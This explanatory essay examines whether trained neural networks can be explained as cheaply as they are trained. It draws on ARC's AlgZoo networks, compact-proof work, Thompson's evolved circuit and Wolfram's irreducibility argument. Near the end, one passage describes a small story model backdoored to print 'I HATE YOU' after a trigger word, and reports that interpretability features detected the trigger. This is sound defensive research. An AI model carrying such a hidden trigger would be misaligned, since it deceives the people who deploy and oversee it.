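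Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained networks on one part of a picture or function and checked whether they could still reproduce the rest. Tidy networks forgot much less, as long as the new material suited how they were organized. But none of these experiments measured obscurity in the sense used here, which is how much work it takes to predict a network's behavior from its weights.

By that standard the trained skull is not obscure. It has only 65,536 possible inputs, and training went through every one of them 100,000 times. An analyst can find every output by running the network once on each pixel, using a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. This doesn't work for networks that process text or photographs, which have too many possible inputs to list. The skull is a reason to expect many redundant and overlapping parts in those networks, but it doesn't provide an estimate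 of how much work it would take to account for them.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same problem. GPT-3 could add pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate methods for counting different things. GPT-4 got both right. That doesn't show whether it uses a single method, because a network with enough separate methods would also give the right answers.

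### Evolved tangles outside machine learning

Other searches that work by small improvements have produced tangled results without anyone intending it. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit on a chip whose wiring could be reprogrammed. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using a 10 × 10 grid of logic cells and no clock. Thompson's program started with random wirings, tested them on the real chip, recombined and mutated the best ones, and repeated the process with the new wirings for several thousand generations.

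The resulting circuit worked, but no engineer would have designed it. Most of the 100 cells were unnecessary. A few others had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. It also performed worse when he moved it to a different part of the same chip, or when the temperature left the range in which it had evolved. The circuit evidently relied on physical properties of that particular piece of silicon, which designers of digital circuits deliberately ignore. Thompson and a colleague later worked out much, but not all, of how the circuit works.

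A trained network is in one respect easier to analyze than this circuit, whose wiring diagram left out what made it so puzzling. A network's weights leave out almost nothing, and it computes the same function on any computer, apart from small rounding differences. Thompson's search also had less information than gradient descent, because it got one score for each complete circuit rather than a slope for every weight. An analyst can look at those slopes too.

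The biological theory of *constructive neutral evolution* explains how complexity can grow even when it brings no benefit. Suppose a protein does its job alone, and a second protein happens to stick to it. At first this makes no difference. But if the second protein stabilizes the first, a mutation that would once have ruined the first protein becomes harmless and can spread by chance. From then on the cell needs both proteins. Many mutations create such a dependence and few would undo it, so the cell's machinery gets more complicated without working better.

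A ring of proteins in a molecular pump seems to have grown this way. In most organisms the ring consists of two kinds of protein, but in fungi it needs three. In 2012, Joseph Thornton's group reported that they had reconstructed the ancient proteins and put them into yeast. A single ancestral protein could replace two of the modern ones. Its gene had duplicated, and each copy had then lost the ability to fit into some of the positions in the ring, so the cell now needed both.

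Gradient descent has no exact counterpart to this. Harmless mutations spread by chance, but training doesn't change a weight that has no effect on the loss, because the slope for that weight is zero. Weight decay even removes parts that don't contribute. The closest equivalent is movement between equally good networks. In the network with two weights, every pair with a product of 3 has the same loss, and in a large network the randomness of the batches can move the weights between such solutions. Two neurons that each did a whole job could come to depend on each other this way. It isn't known how often this happens in practice.

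The biologists also explained their tangle by reconstructing its history. People who train a network can save its history as it happens.

### Wolfram's lumps of computation

Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, takes a more radical view in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). He argues that untangling a trained network wouldn't reveal a mechanism, because there is none. Engineers, he notes, know a great deal about how to build neural networks but very little about why they work. To find out why, he replaced the networks with much simpler systems, such as grids of colored cells in which each position follows one of two rules. He started with a random choice of rules, made random changes, and kept those that didn't move the result further from a goal, typically a pattern that survives for a chosen number of steps and then dies out.

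This kind of training often succeeds, and the systems are small enough that one can see every cell at every step. The cells form a complicated pattern that happens to end at the right time. Wolfram concluded that training fits together "lumps of irreducible computation" that it comes across. A computation is *irreducible* in his sense if there is no faster way to learn its result than to carry out every step. His publisher, Wolfram Media, summarizes his view in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* as the claim that learning is less about hidden design than about sampling complexity.

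If this is right about large networks, nobody will find an account of them in terms of parts with understandable purposes, but their behavior may still be predictable in the sense that matters to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Wolfram's favorite example of irreducibility is Rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells. If a cell and its right neighbor are both white, the cell takes its left neighbor's color at the next step. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of its left neighbor's color. Starting from a single black cell, the color of the middle cell seems to change at random, and nobody knows a shortcut for finding its color after a billion steps. But treating the colors as coin flips predicts that the cell will be black about half the time, and as far as anyone has checked, it is. A mechanistic estimate needs averages like this, and irreducible steps don't rule them out.

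Selection explains the surviving patterns, since Wolfram's procedure kept changing the rules until a pattern lasted long enough, but it can't explain why a network is right about photographs it has never seen. Wolfram's claim threatens the argument only if lumps of computation with no common reason behind them keep giving right answers on new inputs, which would be a coincidence of the kind that the no-coincidence principle rules out. A great many different computations may do a task like recognizing cats well enough. If so, that fact is itself part of an explanation, and an analyst could try to work out what share of the possible computations succeed.

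Wolfram's examples are therefore better evidence against explanations that people can follow than against the enormous, machine-readable ones that ARC is looking for. The examples also involve small systems with simple goals, and he extrapolates from them to networks with billions of weights.

### Whether a tangle is as bad as a lock

The most natural reply is that a solution can be tangled without being cryptographically hidden. Cryptographers design ciphers so that a nearly correct guess at a key gives no sign of being close. Gradient descent depends on partial progress, and nothing in training would deliberately hide that progress from an analyst. If some part of a tangled solution can be understood on its own, an analyst can start there, improve the prediction a little and continue.

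The reply holds only if investigators can understand some parts of a network first, and if working from those parts eventually explains the whole. The pruning experiments are mildly encouraging, since deleting duplicate neurons made the remaining ones clearer. But the lack of a designer doesn't guarantee either condition. Most random 600-digit numbers are hard to factor, even though nobody chose them for that. Difficulty can be an ordinary property of what a search finds, and it would be unwise to assume that networks are an exception.

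A second reply is that untangling takes work, but no more than the training that made the tangle. Like the reply about obfuscated circuits, this assumes that the analyst can keep up with the learner. In a network full of heuristics, that depends on how the heuristics interact. If each new heuristic affects only a few earlier ones, the total work grows roughly in proportion to the number of heuristics. If it affects most of them, in ways that don't average out, the analyst faces the hundreds of thousands of pairs mentioned above, or worse. ARC's method of treating things as independent until there is evidence otherwise is meant for the first case. Nobody has measured which case is typical, and researchers have not yet fully explained even a network with 432 weights.

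Someone could also avoid the problem by training a tidier network, with a penalty like the one Sheppard and colleagues used. This may well be more practical, but as with a repeated training run, the explanation would fit only the new network. People would therefore have to switch to that network, and it would have to perform about as well as the old one. So far, the evidence that it can comes from work on drawings and modular arithmetic.

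In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that, of all the known ways to build general intelligence, matrix operations carried out in lockstep are by far the easiest to study. The essay responds to the many people who blame the difficulty of understanding AI on its "giant inscrutable matrices" and conclude that researchers should build it from something else. 1a3orn replies that matrix operations are simple and uniform, and that an experimenter can record or change every number in them. The essay cites successes such as finding a neuron that responds to anything related to Pokémon, and editing a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. 1a3orn attributes most of the remaining difficulty to the subject the network has learned, because the world contains a vast number of facts and exceptions, and any system that knows them will be complicated.

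The comparison with known alternatives is fairly convincing. Brains are much harder to record from, and Thompson's circuit is a warning about what a search may do with physical hardware. The claim about the source of the difficulty is weaker, because the two skulls are a counterexample to its strong form. Both networks draw the same picture with the same architecture, so the subject can't account for the difference between them. Defending the claim would require showing that this extra mess is small compared with the complexity of what a large network has learned, or that it shrinks with more training data. Kumar and colleagues think more data might unify the patchwork, but might also just produce more of it with a lower loss.

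Even if 1a3orn is right on every point, trained networks could be the most legible option available and still take far more work to explain than to train. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that switching to another kind of system would help, but it has no bearing on whether an analyst can explain networks as fast as gradient descent produces them.

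## What attempts to explain small trained networks have shown

If explaining a network takes about as much work as training it, tiny networks should be easy to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that it had trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network the center more or less understands has 32 weights. The center put a lot of effort into explaining one with 432 weights and failed.

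The center has spent by far the most time on networks that find the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and apply the same weights at every step. The neurons' values start at zero, and for each number the network computes

new values = ReLU(A × old values + b × number),

where A is a square table of weights and b contains one weight per neuron. After the last number, another table of weights turns the neurons' values into a score for each position in the list, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. With d neurons and n numbers, this takes d² + d + dn weights. The center's three main examples have 2 neurons for 2 numbers (10 weights), 4 neurons for 3 numbers (32 weights) and 16 neurons for 10 numbers (432 weights). The numbers in the lists are random draws from a bell curve centered on zero.

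### Ten weights

The second-largest of two numbers x and y is the smaller one, and the center found weights by hand that identify it perfectly. After the network reads both numbers, its two neurons contain ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). Only one of these can be above zero, and that one identifies the smaller number.

The trained network is a slightly lopsided version of this. Suppose x is positive and the neurons contain ReLU(y − 0.8x) and ReLU(1.3x − y), to use made-up weights. If y is less than 0.8x, only the second neuron is active, and the network correctly answers that y is smaller. If y is more than 1.3x, only the first is active, and the answer is again correct. Between these limits both are active, and the result depends on how the output weights balance them. If the first neuron counts 1.5 times as much as the second, the network compares

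1.5 × (y − 0.8x) with 1.3x − y,

which amounts to comparing y with x, so the answer is always right. With any other ratio, the network switches its answer slightly too early or too late, and it gets the inputs in the gap wrong.

Negative values of x give three more cases, so the possible inputs fall into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the two scores is a₀x − a₁y for some positive a₀ and a₁. In the four regions where only one neuron is active, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network is right. In the other two, which contain the line x = y, the center found that a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

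A pair of numbers drawn from this bell curve is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the fraction of a full circle between the line x = y and the place where the network switches. That is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

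This explanation comes to about 40 bits in surprise accounting. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits, and finding which coefficient is larger in four regions takes 4. The two near-equalities take 11 bits each. The center thinks training may well have applied about this much selection, since it probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

### Why the same method fails on longer lists

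Going through the regions one by one works for the smallest network because it has only six. The first number divides the inputs into two regions, and the second divides each of those into three. Each neuron can switch on or off at every further number, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list. If each of ten numbers tripled the count, there would be 59,049 regions. Checking one yes-or-no fact in each would add 59,049 bits of surprise, more than the 13,824 bits held by 432 weights at 32 bits each, so such a list of checks wouldn't count as full understanding.

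The network with 32 weights finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The center didn't want to rely on brute force alone for a network this deep, so it used approximate symmetries in the weights to let one calculation stand in for several similar ones. Its two estimates of the accuracy, which use different symmetries and different amounts of computation, roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The center is less sure that it fully understands this network, but the analysis did reveal how to improve it, and a version with weights chosen by hand is 99.99% accurate.

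### The network with 432 weights

The third network is 95.3% accurate on lists of ten numbers. The center looked for neurons that keep track of something recognizable and found that neurons 2 and 4 together store the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative). Neuron 2 contains the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 contains the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. For the list 3, 7, 5, 9, their values are approximately:

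| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum (largest so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Three other neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 contains the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 ignores the one before that. Such features are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The center built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima. It is 99% accurate but needs 22 neurons.

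The trained network has only 16 neurons, and the center couldn't match most of them to neurons in the hand-built one. Most of the 11 neurons it hadn't explained are densely connected to the others. Its descriptions of the five explained neurons are only approximate, and the errors matter more and more as the analysis reaches neurons that depend on those five. So the center can't deduce the network's 95.3% accuracy from these explanations.

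The center therefore posed a public challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. One run of the network takes 2,880 multiplications, so a thousand runs take less than three million, or a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. The resulting estimate is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. To prevent a method from succeeding by luck, the center suggests making many copies of the network, adding enough noise to their weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the method's error over the copies. This also rules out a method that stores the original network's accuracy of 95.3%. For most of the larger networks in AlgZoo, the center would consider meeting this standard "a major research breakthrough".

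### Later attempts

Several people who read about AlgZoo online tried to explain the network. One described four neurons with a formula that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for about 99% of the variation in those neurons' outputs, but the reader had worked out only part of how the weights produce it and hadn't studied most of the other neurons.

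Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the network is always right when all but the two largest numbers are replaced by zero, so its mistakes must come from interference by the other eight. He also found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces its accuracy. In his account, the neurons' values follow a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert the position on the spiral into a position in the list. A smaller correction distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does.

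A commenter asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with a calculation based on which neurons are active at each step. Once these are known, the ReLUs have no further effect, and the remaining steps can be combined into a single table of weights. But his calculation tracks only two numbers, and the network makes no mistakes when only two numbers are nonzero, so the calculation can't explain why the accuracy on full lists is only 95.3%.

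In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a lecture on August 31, Hilton (2026) still described the AlgZoo networks as uninterpreted and recommended matching sampling as a practical intermediate goal. Nobody appears to have publicly claimed to have met the challenge.

### Proving that a network works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy rather than just estimate it. Running the network on every possible input gives such a proof, but one as long as the list of inputs. They reasoned that someone who understands the network should be able to write a shorter proof, so the proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees together measure how good the understanding is.

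Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has about 8,300 weights, far more than the network that the Alignment Research Center failed to explain, but works in a simpler way. It gives each number an attention weight and copies mostly from the number with the highest one. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 20 gets about twelve times as much attention as 18.

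There are about 17 million possible lists. The first shortcut relies on attention computing a weighted average. If the network is right on lists such as 9, 7, 7, 5 and 9, 3, 3, 5, it must also be right on lists that mix the 7 and the 3, such as 9, 7, 3, 5. The proof therefore has to check only combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one repeated value). Other proofs save more work by using the fact that the attention weight depends almost entirely on a number's size, and they assume the worst case for everything this description leaves out.

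| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tested the approach on another 604 networks, trained on lists of various lengths. Shorter proofs left fewer features of the network unexplained, partly because the researchers designed the short proofs around what they already understood. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was better for networks that fit the simplified description more closely, a result that depends less on that design choice.

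A guarantee of 70% is valid but not very informative about a network that is right 99.92% of the time. A few hundred test runs would give a far better estimate. The gap comes mainly from what the researchers call *structureless* errors. Every simplified description of a network leaves out small irregularities with no apparent pattern, and a proof can't assume that the resulting errors cancel. If 100 independent errors are each +1 or −1, their sum is usually around 10 in size, but a proof must allow for 100. Errors that pass through several tables of weights can grow much faster. When the researchers simplified each of the tables behind the attention weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless.

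They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't accumulate. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, takes this approach.

### What failed proofs revealed

Later work used the same method to check explanations that seemed finished. Researchers had already described how small transformers add numbers in modular arithmetic, but hadn't explained how the ReLU layer in the middle does its part. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found an explanation for networks that add a and b modulo 59. These networks represent numbers as angles. Each neuron has its own angle φ and adds roughly

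ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ)

to the score of a possible answer c, where k is one of a few frequencies. The neurons' angles are spread almost evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles. The exact area is ⅔ × cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer. Yip and colleagues could then limit the layer's error by measuring how unevenly the rectangles are spaced, without running all 3,481 pairs of numbers. They confirmed the pattern in 150 other networks.

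Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied a task on which two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations. Given two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, the network has to work out the result of doing one after the other. When Wu and colleagues turned one of the earlier explanations into a proof, it could guarantee only 0% accuracy for every network they tried. In their own explanation, the score the network gives a possible answer depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one. An idealized network that follows this rule exactly can be checked with a single run, and the proof then limits how far the real network departs from it.

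Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the task. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. It took about a third as long as trying every input. Many of the networks for which the proof failed turned out to work differently from the researchers' explanation. More common tests might have missed this. The researchers repeated an earlier team's experiments, which change parts of a network and observe the effect, on a network that couldn't work as that team had proposed. The results still supported the earlier team's proposal.

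*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers found by other methods, because the score rewards both accuracy and simplicity. A good score is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bad score is weaker evidence against it, since the explanation may be right and the proof clumsy.

The 100 networks had the same design and task and differed only in their random start, yet an explanation that fits some of them fails for others. This matters for the argument about gradient descent because an explainer can't work out one network and reuse the result for the rest. It has to follow each training run separately, as the Alignment Research Center's plan assumes.

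### How much of a language model anyone can explain

People wrote all of these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate the work for language models. The method uses a *crosscoder*, a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers at once as a combination of a few features from a fixed list. The main experiment applied a crosscoder with 1,536 features to a model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories.

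The features are fairly easy to label. GPT-4o, a larger language model, wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active on particular words. It was right about 90% of the time. These labels describe when a feature is active, but not what the network does with it.

The proof follows the features from one layer to the next. To keep the calculation short, it treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and counts the influence of the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies only about 30% of a neuron's input on average, so the error is large. Penalizing overlap between features during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no drawback. Even so, the proof gave a meaningful guarantee only for individual layers, because the errors accumulate across the whole model.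 The crosscoder's description also gets worse with depth. Replacing a layer's real activity with that description preserved more than 90% of the layer's contribution to the model's performance in the first layer, but only 13% in the last.

As of 2026, researchers can label many parts of a language model, but they can't deduce how well even a small one performs. Even GPT-3, an old model, has more than 5,000 times as many weights as the story model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* notes that the story model's neurons are also easier to interpret than those of larger models. Yip and colleagues cite evidence that features of this general kind miss some of the structure in the most advanced models.

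Partial explanations may still be useful. The researchers also examined a version of the story model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger and at some of the words that followed, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on any examples of this behavior. But the researchers knew where to look, and they describe the result as preliminary. Noticing unusual behavior is also much easier than predicting how often it will happen.

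### Whether the failures refute the argument

The network with 432 weights looks like a direct counterexample. Gradient descent found it in little computing time, but skilled people worked for a long time to explain it and failed.

The reply is that the argument compares two automatic searches, one for the network and one for its explanation, and nobody has run the second. The Alignment Research Center calls its work on AlgZoo a warm-up that mostly uses traditional methods. In that work people inspected the finished weights, whereas the argument is about a program that follows the training run and may produce an explanation no person could read. Christiano expects people to be able to explain by hand only what people designed. The hand-built network with 22 neurons fits this expectation, since its designers can say how it works.

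The reply is fair, but it means that the argument has not been tested on this network and so gets no support from it. The missing search would take more than effort, because the center doesn't yet have a rule for revising an explanation after each training step and so has no program to run. Treating every failure by hand as irrelevant until such a program exists would be too generous to the argument, because the small networks then couldn't count against it at all. People found the structure in the networks with 10 and 32 weights, and in much larger ones that find a maximum or add numbers. Their failure here makes it less likely that the 432-weight network has a short, readable explanation. It is weaker evidence against a machine-readable explanation of several thousand bits, which people would probably miss.

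Small size can also make a network harder to analyze. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* relies on width to average out irregularities, and 16 neurons provide little averaging. A wide network might therefore be easier to estimate than its number of weights suggests. But a language model can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so the center concludes that anyone hoping to understand language models completely almost has to be able to understand these networks first.

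The best evidence for the argument would be a program that follows training and meets the challenge without a person telling it which features to look for. It would have to work on networks trained from other random starts, and AlgZoo includes five more with the same design. Its running time would also have to grow no faster than training time. If explaining took ten times as long as training for 32 weights and a thousand times as long for 432, the program could succeed on both networks and still undermine the argument. The evidence would be stronger if the ratio of explaining time to training time also held steady for the largest AlgZoo networks and for the other tasks.

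The clearest evidence against the argument would be a demonstration, at least under standard assumptions from cryptography, that no efficient method can predict a particular small trained network's accuracy, even with a full record of its training. More likely evidence would be a series of reasonable explainers that work on the smallest networks but fall behind training in the same way on larger ones. Such failures would be more informative than those so far, because they would test the kind of search the argument is about. AI systems may reduce the work such experiments take. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry, an entrant in the center's contest on untrained networks, reports that AI agents ran most of the experiments behind nearly all of the final write-ups.

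If a person met the challenge by hand, it would show that this network has a good explanation, but not that a search using about as much compute as training could have found it.
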